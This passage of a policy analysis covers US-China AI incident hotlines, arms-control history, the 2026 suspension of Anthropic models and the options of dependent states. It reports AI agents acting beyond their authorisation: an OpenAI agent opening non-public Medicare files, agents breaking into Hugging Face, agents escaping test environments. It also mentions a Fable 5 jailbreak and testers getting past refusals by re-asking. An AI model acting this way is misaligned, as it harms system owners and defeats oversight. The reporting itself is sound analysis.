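Companies also have commercial reasons to refuse, since they compete with Chinese developers and accuse some of them of distilling their models. If companies thought Washington would pass on what they told it, they might tell it less, which would leave American testers worse informed. The two governments could more easily start by sharing methods their own testers had developed.

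Governments also have less control over AI knowledge than they had over warhead designs. Researchers in the United States and China work together on AI more than those in any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues, and in 2017 China overtook the United Kingdom as the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in China introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI worldwide. Refusing an official exchange would not stop researchers from sharing ideas, though it might protect details that companies do not publish.

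A permissive action link (PAL) locks a nuclear weapon without making its explosion any larger. Its biggest difference from many AI safety methods is that those methods also improve the system they are meant to make safe. Ding's distinction between simple and complex technology is therefore not enough to decide what to share. The four-word prompt "Think step by step" is much simpler than any lock, and it made models more capable.

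The safeguards on an open-weight model are easier to remove than the lock on a warhead that an army is guarding. Proposals for "permissive action links for AI", named after those warhead locks, would have to overcome this problem. They might work for models that stay on a company's servers, but developers already find those models easiest to control.

AI tests go out of date quickly. A trial that showed little uplift from one model is weak evidence about a more capable model released six months later, and testers may need harder tasks to measure the difference. The two governments would therefore have to keep exchanging methods. This would give each more chances to learn the other's secrets, but also a reason not to abuse the exchange, because a government caught doing so could lose access to the next version of the tests.

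## Whether a warning would be sent, answered and believed

Two governments can take months to decide which safety tests to exchange, but a warning about a runaway AI agent is useful only if it arrives in time. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 has no track record yet, so the best evidence about it comes from older agreements between rivals.

### The line to Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had to bargain through diplomatic channels that sometimes delayed their messages. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2024) describes American officials struggling with contradictory letters from Khrushchev. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces the idea of a direct link to 1958, when Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, suggested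 it to American officials. Negotiations stalled until the crisis showed both governments why they needed a direct link.

In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) required each side to keep its end working continuously and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The link was for emergencies, but the memorandum did not define an emergency or require anyone to send a message. According to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, a telegraph cable ran from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. The two sides chose written messages because a leader on the telephone might speak in haste, and an interpreter might get him wrong. In *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, Kennedy called the link a first step towards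 reducing the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation".

The hotline between Washington and Moscow had its first serious test in June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan in the Six-Day War. The Soviet Union supported the Arab states, and the United States was close to Israel. Neither President Lyndon Johnson nor the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline in the three weeks before the war, although the danger was growing. They then exchanged 20 messages in six days, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, part of the official American record.

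The most useful exchange came on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty. American aircraft were on their way to investigate, and Soviet commanders might have thought they were joining the war, so Johnson told Kosygin what the planes were doing. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. An AI channel would have much the same job of letting a state explain an alarming event that involves its own forces before a rival can misread it.

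Kosygin could check some of what Johnson told him. Soviet media had accused the United States of taking part in the fighting, and on 6 June Johnson denied it, telling Kosygin "you know where our carriers are". Soviet officials asked the crews of their own ships in the Mediterranean, who reported that American planes had not been involved, and Soviet media dropped the accusation. If Washington told Beijing that an AI agent had escaped by accident, Chinese officials would have much less evidence to check the claim against.

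On 10 June Kosygin also used the link to threaten Soviet military action if Israel did not stop fighting. Johnson made no counter-threat, and the fighting ended that day. Simon and Simon give most of the credit to level-headed Americans and consider the link a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis.

The equipment was fast enough. According to notes in the Office of the Historian's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*, one Soviet message on 6 June took three minutes to reach Washington and another five to reach Johnson. The American reply left about two hours later, so faster machines would have saved a few minutes at most. Speed also had a drawback, because slower contacts could not keep up with the leaders' exchange. On 10 June a KGB officer tried over lunch to find out how Washington might respond to Soviet intervention, but it was too late to affect what the leaders told each other.

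The United States and Russia later extended this kind of contact to cyberattacks. In 2013 they decided to send formal questions about serious cyber incidents through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, according to an announcement archived by the American Presidency Project. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used this link to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election, NBC Philadelphia reports. The Kremlin's spokesman dismissed the link as "an ordinary communication line", a description that VOA's *Kremlin* rated false. It is hard to tell whether the warning changed anything in Moscow, but the 2013 decision is a useful model for AI because it extended an already staffed line to a new kind of incident.

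### Chernobyl and the duty to report

Soviet officials did not warn neighbouring countries when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant found radioactive contamination that had not come from their own reactors, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening. By the end of September, governments had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

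Unlike the 1963 memorandum, the convention requires governments to warn other countries of an accident that may send a significant amount of radiation across a border. They must immediately tell the countries at risk what happened, when and where, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is optional, so the duty doesn't cover the technology governments have most reason to hide. An AI agreement might likewise require governments to report accidents with commercial agents but let them choose whether to report accidents with military ones.

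Governments have not always given such warnings. Japan reported to the IAEA after the Fukushima accident in 2011, but no government reported a release in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected the radioactive isotope ruthenium-106. Scientists used radiation measurements and weather records to trace it to the southern Urals, and Russia denied that its nuclear complex there was responsible. A government can stay silent even under a binding duty. Outsiders can still work out roughly where a radioactive release began, but an AI agent that works through rented servers leaves a less reliable trail.

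### Calls that Beijing did not take

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that the US government said was spying. The Pentagon asked for a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China refused. Its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

America and China already had a hotline between their presidents, agreed in 1998, and another between their defence ministries, agreed in 2008. They wanted these lines largely because they feared that an encounter at sea or in the air might escalate. But neither agreement guaranteed that anyone would answer a call. After a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided in 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone in Beijing. Kurt Campbell, then President Biden's senior adviser on Asia, said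 in 2021 that the hotline had rung in an empty room. China has also cut off military talks as a punishment, as it did after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Xi agreed at Woodside 15 months later to resume them.

American officials want these lines most when relations are bad, while China tends to treat them as a benefit of good relations. China has a reasonable military argument for its position. If a reliable line made close encounters less dangerous, American ships and aircraft might come close more often.

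Chinese officers have answered American calls when they had a reason to listen. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, called his counterpart, Li Zuocheng, because intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack. Li took the call, and Milley told him no attack was coming. A warning about an escaped American AI agent would resemble Milley's call more than Austin's, because it would explain something that already worried Beijing. If Washington instead asked whether a Chinese AI agent was inside an American network, Beijing could easily leave the question unanswered, because answering might mean accepting blame.

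### The promise not to steal

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of business secrets for commercial advantage. American officials believed that Chinese government hackers were stealing trade secrets for Chinese companies. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with such hacking in 2014, and by the summer of 2015 it was considering sanctions. The two governments also promised to respond to each other's requests for help with cybercrime and to set up a regular dialogue and a hotline. The agreement did not prohibit spying for other purposes or provide for inspections.

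The American security company FireEye published the best-known evidence on compliance in June 2016. It counted intrusions by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. The number of compromised networks fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016, but the decline started in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye pointed to other likely causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so some of the fall may be due to hackers hiding better.

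In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two men, whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with a long hacking campaign against companies. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the hacking violated China's 2015 commitment. China denied the accusations. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and Beijing had less to gain from good relations with Washington. The 2015 agreement may have reinforced a decline in hacking that had already begun, but it is weak evidence that a promise alone can restrain hackers.

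### What an inspector learns

American officials could at least look for stolen files, since victims sometimes found them missing. Inspection could reveal broken promises that leave no such trace, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that it carries its own risk. Inspectors must see enough to know that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that their own government could use what they learn to attack that state.

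Iraq had this problem in the 1990s. To be sure that it had no banned weapons, inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office in charge of hiding the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in those palaces, and the same office protected him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and that belief contributed to the 2003 war.

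Coe and Vaynman express the need for detection as an inequality. Suppose a state that arms in secret has a chance λ of succeeding in each period. The attempt costs k, and success would be worth W. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, the other side detects it with probability τ. The cheat loses the rewards of the agreement, worth S, if it succeeds (because new weapons soon become known) or if the other side detects the attempt first. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the state keeps its promise if

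(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λW − k

Suppose, for illustration, that W is 100, S is 20 and k is 1. The other side must then be able to detect at least 39% of unfinished attempts if the chance of success is 10%, and 94% if it is 20%. Suppose also that inspections able to detect more than 60% would reveal how to attack the inspected state. If the chance of success is 10%, the two sides can agree on any detection rate between 39% and 60%. If it is 20%, they cannot agree at all, even though both would be better off with a deal.

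Some arms limits can be verified without inspectors. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited large warships by treaty because these ships took years to build and spies could watch the work. In the 1970s satellites made it possible to count missiles in fixed silos. Mobile missiles were harder to count, and in the 1980s both superpowers rejected "anytime, anywhere" inspections. They eventually agreed to more limited inspections, helped by a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

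A promise about how armies use AI would be much harder to check. On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. An army could have an officer supervise the software while inspectors watched, then let it act alone an hour later. To rule this out, inspectors would have to examine the command system, and a government that understands its rival's command system is better placed to disable it. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be most intrusive for weapons that are small, quick to deploy, spread over many sites or similar to civilian products, and military AI software can be all of these.

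States also don't want to give up valuable civilian uses of a technology to limit military ones, as Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception*. A neutral inspector could help if both sides trusted it to reveal only whether a state was complying, but the CIA's conduct in Iraq gives states a reason to doubt that it would. Better technical methods would achieve little by themselves. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both governments must first be open to a deal.

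An incident channel avoids most of this difficulty because it needs no inspectors. But a smaller version of the problem arises if Beijing doubts a warning. The best proof that an agent escaped by accident might be its developer's records, which could also reveal what the agent can do and which software flaws it used. Like the negotiators who settled on a factory sensor, the two governments could agree in advance to share a few facts that would help show whether the escape was accidental, such as the agent's assigned task and when it left its test environment.

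### Who would have to talk

Someone has to understand the warning and be able to act on it. Asia Society Center for China Analysis' *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published in 2026 before the September agreement, finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments. The officials who know most about testing AI models often lack the power to make decisions, while those who have the power lack the expertise. The main bodies that would have to work together are:

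| Job | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); National Nuclear Security Administration, for nuclear risks | Research institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Dealing with cyberattacks | National Security Agency (NSA); Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency; Office of the National Cyber Director | Ministry of Public Security; Ministry of State Security |
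| Setting rules for developers | Commerce Department, through export controls | Cyberspace Administration; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
| Talking to the other government | Treasury; State Department | Foreign Ministry; Commerce Ministry |

CAISI has more experience testing frontier models than any other American government body, but it relies on voluntary agreements with developers and cannot stop a release. It also has little political protection. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. The NSA has more power and considerable expertise, but Chinese officials would be wary of sharing details with an American spy agency. Bessent has influence with the president and runs the talks, but his staff is small and the Treasury has little background in AI.

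A June 2026 executive order may close part of the American gap. It encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most capable models before release, so that security agencies and CAISI can test how well the models can hack. But the test that decides which models are covered is secret, so American officials may be unable to tell their Chinese counterparts what the threshold is.

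In China, the Foreign Ministry can speak to Washington but cannot direct the security agencies or the industrial planners. The closest Chinese counterpart to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions that does not test models itself, although some of its members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make it an awkward partner. The Cyberspace Administration has real power over developers and answers to a party commission in which Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has a senior position. The Asia Society Center for China Analysis thinks threat assessments from this system would probably reach the top leaders quickly.

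In the hypothetical Chengdu hospital case, a warning might go from the developer to CAISI, then to the Treasury, then to China's Foreign Ministry and finally to the Ministry of Public Security, which could help the hospital. Each office could delay the warning or leave out an important technical detail. It would be faster for technical staff to contact each other directly and copy in the diplomats, but someone senior would have to authorise this before an emergency.

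The Asia Society analysis attributes the end of the Geneva talks, which generalist diplomats and White House staff had run, to the same gap. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Jake Sullivan said that the incoming Trump team did not seem particularly interested, and it could have dropped the talks even if they had been well staffed. Changes of leadership do not always hurt cooperation. Jane Vaynman's 2026 book argues that the uncertainty they create can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*.

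### Which conditions hold for AI

On this record, the channel would probably work best when relations with Beijing were good and an American company had already reported an accident to Washington. It would be least reliable for a suspected attack during a quarrel, when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

Johnson could warn Kosygin about the aircraft because the US Navy had told him where they were going. A president will learn that an AI agent has escaped only if its developer notices and reports it, and OpenAI took months to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Nuclear plants already had government regulators when the 1986 convention required states to report accidents. The United States has no comparable system for AI, though it could create one without Beijing's help. Both governments have some reason to send a warning, since each would rather admit an accident than face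 retaliation for what looked like an attack.

Past channels also needed someone on duty and a leader who wanted to listen. The 1963 memorandum at least required each government to keep the line working. By 17 November 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing had said publicly who would staff the AI channel, according to EconoTimes. Both have reason to listen to news about runaway AI agents. But Beijing has refused calls on working lines before, and it might do so again if the trade truce, which runs out in January, collapses. A written promise to keep the AI channel open during other disputes would help more than better equipment.

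A warning is easier to believe when the other side can check it. Moscow had ships near the fighting in 1967, and European scientists could measure the ruthenium in the air. Neither Washington nor Beijing can see inside the other's AI companies, but the victim of an intrusion has its own records. Hugging Face knew agents had broken in before it learned whose they were. If a warning gave the times of an agent's logins and the accounts it used, the victim could check them against its records within minutes. A match would show that the sender knew which agent was responsible, but it could not prove that the intrusion was an accident.

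## What countries that depend on others' models have done

The alert channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up would connect only their two governments. Most countries that a runaway agent could harm would be left out, and few of them have frontier models of their own to bargain with.

The two-speed game shows how weak these countries' position is. Suppose a third country builds no frontier models but suffers as much from each accident abroad as a rival would. With the earlier numbers and a 5% chance of an accident, it expects to lose 4 for each state that goes Fast, or 8 if both do. It gains nothing from the race, so it would like both states to be Careful. But each of them is 5 better off going Fast, whatever the other does, so the third country would have to pay them more than 10 in total to slow down, which is more than the 8 it would save. Two such countries would save 16 together and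 could afford the payment, although each would rather the other paid.

Real countries can offer things other than money, such as a large market or skilled testers. In June 2026, America's allies found that these counted for little when the US government was alarmed.

### Eighteen days without Mythos and Fable

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had launched Fable 5, a general-use model in the same class as Mythos, three days earlier, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it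 disabled both models for everyone.

The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, which essentially meant asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no evidence that would let outsiders judge.

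The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter: a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation meant to keep exports away from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Applying these grounds to every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries, had no precedent.

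It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users receive answers to their prompts but never see the model's parameters or source code. The department could reply that distillation lets users copy a model's abilities from its answers. But under the department's own rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program is not an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

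Four members of Congress, two from each party, questioned the department about the law and the facts in a letter of 18 June published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The department withdrew its order a week later, so the courts may never rule on the order.

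European officials responded that shared danger calls for cooperation. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, called the risks from such models "a shared challenge" and said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026).

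Britain asked for an exemption from the Anthropic ban, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. TNW's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that Brussels also raised its case for access with the White House.

The US eased the controls for Americans first. On 26 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic said the government had approved its use by American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Allied pressure may have helped,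 but no ally is known to have won its own exemption.

Not every ally got the stronger model when the controls were lifted, because Anthropic offers Mythos only to selected organisations. In late May, the company had proposed giving access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by Business Standard. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not use. The American order caused only part of the delay, since Anthropic and the EU also spent months negotiating the type and scope of access.

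In late June, while the restrictions were in force, the EU and several European governments gave Washington something it wanted by joining Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of critical minerals and other inputs for AI. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the EU also sent a delegation to plan a technology dialogue covering frontier models. But the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help design controls on access "rather than having something that gets imposed".

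The ban was meant to keep a hacking tool from America's enemies. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban also covered cyber defenders in partner countries, who therefore lost a tool they could use for defence.

### Building, buying or downloading

Many Europeans concluded that they should depend less on the United States. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the suspension a step towards making such cut-offs normal and proposed ways to increase European autonomy. French politicians wanted more support for Mistral, the leading European developer. Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) described a wider turn towards "sovereign AI", or AI that a country controls itself.

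A state that fears foreign models can build its own without cooperating with the country that makes them, but few states can afford to. The Decoder reports that European researchers disagreed about whether Europe should try. Some wanted a huge joint investment, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Europe is short of large data centres and the electricity to run them, so even a well-funded project would take years.

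The University of Surrey's advice for mid-sized countries falls between these positions. It recommends that they limit their AI investment to what they can afford, particularly skilled people, and negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. A contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, because the company had to obey its own government. A promise from Washington would be worth more, but a president could still break it if they decided that a model was dangerous.

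The cheapest way to escape this dependence is to use Chinese open-weight models, which no government can switch off once they are downloaded. American restrictions on allies may therefore help Chinese developers win foreign customers, which Washington wants to prevent. Allies that switched would still depend on the developer for new versions, and their own staff would have to check whether the model was safe.

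### Testing with and without permission

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can test models with published parameters without anyone's permission. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two such Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier models whose parameters are private. It estimated that the Chinese models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking ability. Most of AISI's internal tests in 2025 had found a gap of 6 to 10 months.

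The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. The testers gave each model five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best models of February, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

The upper figure of 7 months comes from longer simulated attacks, including the 32-step one that Mythos Preview completed in April. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and behind the best models at hacking even when it was new. "4 to 7 months" is therefore a fair summary for GLM-5.2 but understates how far DeepSeek lags on longer attacks. AISI treats these simulations as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them.

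The Chinese models were also cheaper to run. One long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with the American model Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with little money might accept a weaker model at that price, since about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model cost as much as one with Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got around this by asking again.

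AISI did not need the Chinese developers' own services because the models' weights were public. It planned to test Kimi K3 in the same way once Moonshot AI published the weights. Britain can study these models without the Chinese government's help, but only after their release, when nobody can recall them.

AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A country that waits for access loses some of that time. ENISA received Mythos 5 about five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model. GLM-5.2 took four months to catch up with February's models on short tasks. If open-weight models caught up with Mythos as quickly, the preparation time would have run out before ENISA could use it. AISI does not predict that they will, and the Kimi K3 results suggest that Mythos will be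 harder to match.

Outside testers can examine a closed American model before release only if its developer gives them access. AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and in early September the British government said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. But the company released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first letting AISI test it, although similar American organisations had early access, according to a Financial Times report cited in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* adds that this version has relaxed safeguards, so testers would particularly want to examine it.

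Anthropic has not explained its decision. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expects more such refusals because Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, calls the refusal a "worrying precedent" and says that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right, Britain has expertise to bargain with, since a developer that turns AISI away loses a good chance to find its own mistakes, although the developer can still decline the help.

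Some critics want governments to make independent tests compulsory. Britain could require them for models sold there, though a developer might then keep its best model out of the country. An institute that depends on developers' invitations also has a reason to soften its findings. AISI has not obviously done so, since in August it reported that OpenAI and Anthropic agents had taken unauthorised actions during its tests.

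### A warning from the Five Eyes

The heads of the Five Eyes countries' cybersecurity agencies published their joint warning about AI and cyberattacks on 22 June, ten days into the suspension. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) names no country or model and sets up no new channel between governments. It is addressed mainly to business leaders and tells them to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install fixes faster, replace unsupported software, limit who can log in to important systems and practise for a breach.

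The agencies also told defenders to use AI because attackers already do. Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand signed this advice alongside two American agencies, which was awkward because the US government had just cut the four countries' citizens off from two of the best models for defenders. The American agencies that signed had not issued the ban, but the episode shows that countries can cooperate closely on intelligence and still lose access to AI.

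A country can follow most of the other advice without having a frontier model. In the two-speed game, a country that builds no AI cannot change p, the chance of an accident abroad, but it can reduce s, the share of the damage that reaches it. If better security cut s from 0.8 to 0.4, the country's expected loss would fall from 8 to 4, and it would not need anyone else's agreement.

The smaller members of the Five Eyes alliance benefit mainly from shared information. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has no frontier developer to question at home, but it could still warn in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) that AI can find and exploit flaws "at unprecedented speed and scale". Most countries that depend on foreign models belong to no such alliance, so they can read the public statement but not the intelligence behind it.

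### After the Medicare breach

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a Medicare portal. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened. Australia's membership in the Five Eyes did not get it an earlier warning.

At least six weeks of Australia's 12-week wait passed before OpenAI knew what its agent had done. A law requiring the company to report within an hour of discovery would have shortened the wait by between ten days and six weeks, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. To eliminate the rest of the delay, OpenAI would have had to watch its agents more closely. A useful rule would therefore cover monitoring as well as reporting.

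The company faced a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. A hearing lets elected politicians ask in public what happened and why nobody told them, and a company that wants government customers has reason to answer. But a hearing comes after the harm and does not oblige the next developer to behave differently. Redress through the courts may also be difficult, because computer crime laws generally punish people who intend to enter a system without permission, and no person seems to have chosen to enter this one.

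Australia was in a fairly strong position for a dependent country, because the harm was small, the company admitted what had happened, and the two governments were allies. A poorer country that mattered less to OpenAI as a market might get only a written apology. If the agent ran on a downloaded model, the developer would have no record of what it did, so there might be no company to summon.

### International bodies

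The international network of AI safety institutes is the most technical of the bodies these states can use. It began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Through the network, Kenya or Singapore can learn testing methods from larger institutes and take part in joint trials. But membership does not entitle an institute to see an unreleased model, as Britain's experience with Mythos 5.1 shows. China was not among the founders, so the network could not easily settle a dispute over a Chinese model.

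In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It scheduled the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both the panel and the dialogue cover only non-military AI, so they exclude the deliberate attacks that many governments fear most. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Weaker states can outvote the United States in the Assembly, but neither the panel nor the dialogue can give orders to an American company, and Trump, who opposes "globalist regulation", is unlikely to enforce their conclusions.

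China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang presented in Shanghai in July 2025. China suggested Shanghai as the headquarters and said it wanted to help developing countries share in the benefits of AI. This may appeal to governments that worry more about being excluded than about AI agents escaping human control. Anyone can already download Chinese open-weight models, so membership would be worth little unless it brought training, computing power or a real say in the rules. A country that joined might also come to depend on Beijing instead of Washington.

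### What a weaker state can bargain with

These routes differ most in whose permission a state needs:

| What the state does | What it can gain | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Requests access to a closed model | A tool for repairing its own software | The developer's, and in practice Washington's |
| Tests a closed model before release | Early knowledge of new dangers | The developer's |
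| Tests an open-weight model | An estimate of what attackers can now do | Nobody's, once the model is public |
| Shares warnings with allies | Intelligence about threats | Its allies' |
| Holds a hearing after an accident | A public explanation | The company's, if the witnesses and records are abroad |
| Works through the United Nations | A vote on shared principles | The major powers', for anything binding |

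The measures a state can take without anyone else's consent mostly help it understand a danger or protect itself from it. To make a foreign developer more careful, a state needs to be able to withhold something the developer or its government values, and access to a large market is probably the best candidate. The EU's AI Act already requires developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to report serious incidents to the European Commission. Regnier told Axios that European legislation was "not up for negotiation" in the planned dialogue with Washington.

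Fear therefore gives dependent states at least as much reason to seek cooperation as it gives the United States and China, but it gives the builders no reason to accept. Dependent states would do better to make demands together, as the two paying countries in the game would. If Australia alone required foreign companies to monitor their agents and report intrusions quickly, a developer might decide that the Australian market was not worth the trouble. That decision would be harder if Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU had the same rule. Even then, each government would have to accept that its users might lose a model for a while, which is what they complained about in June.
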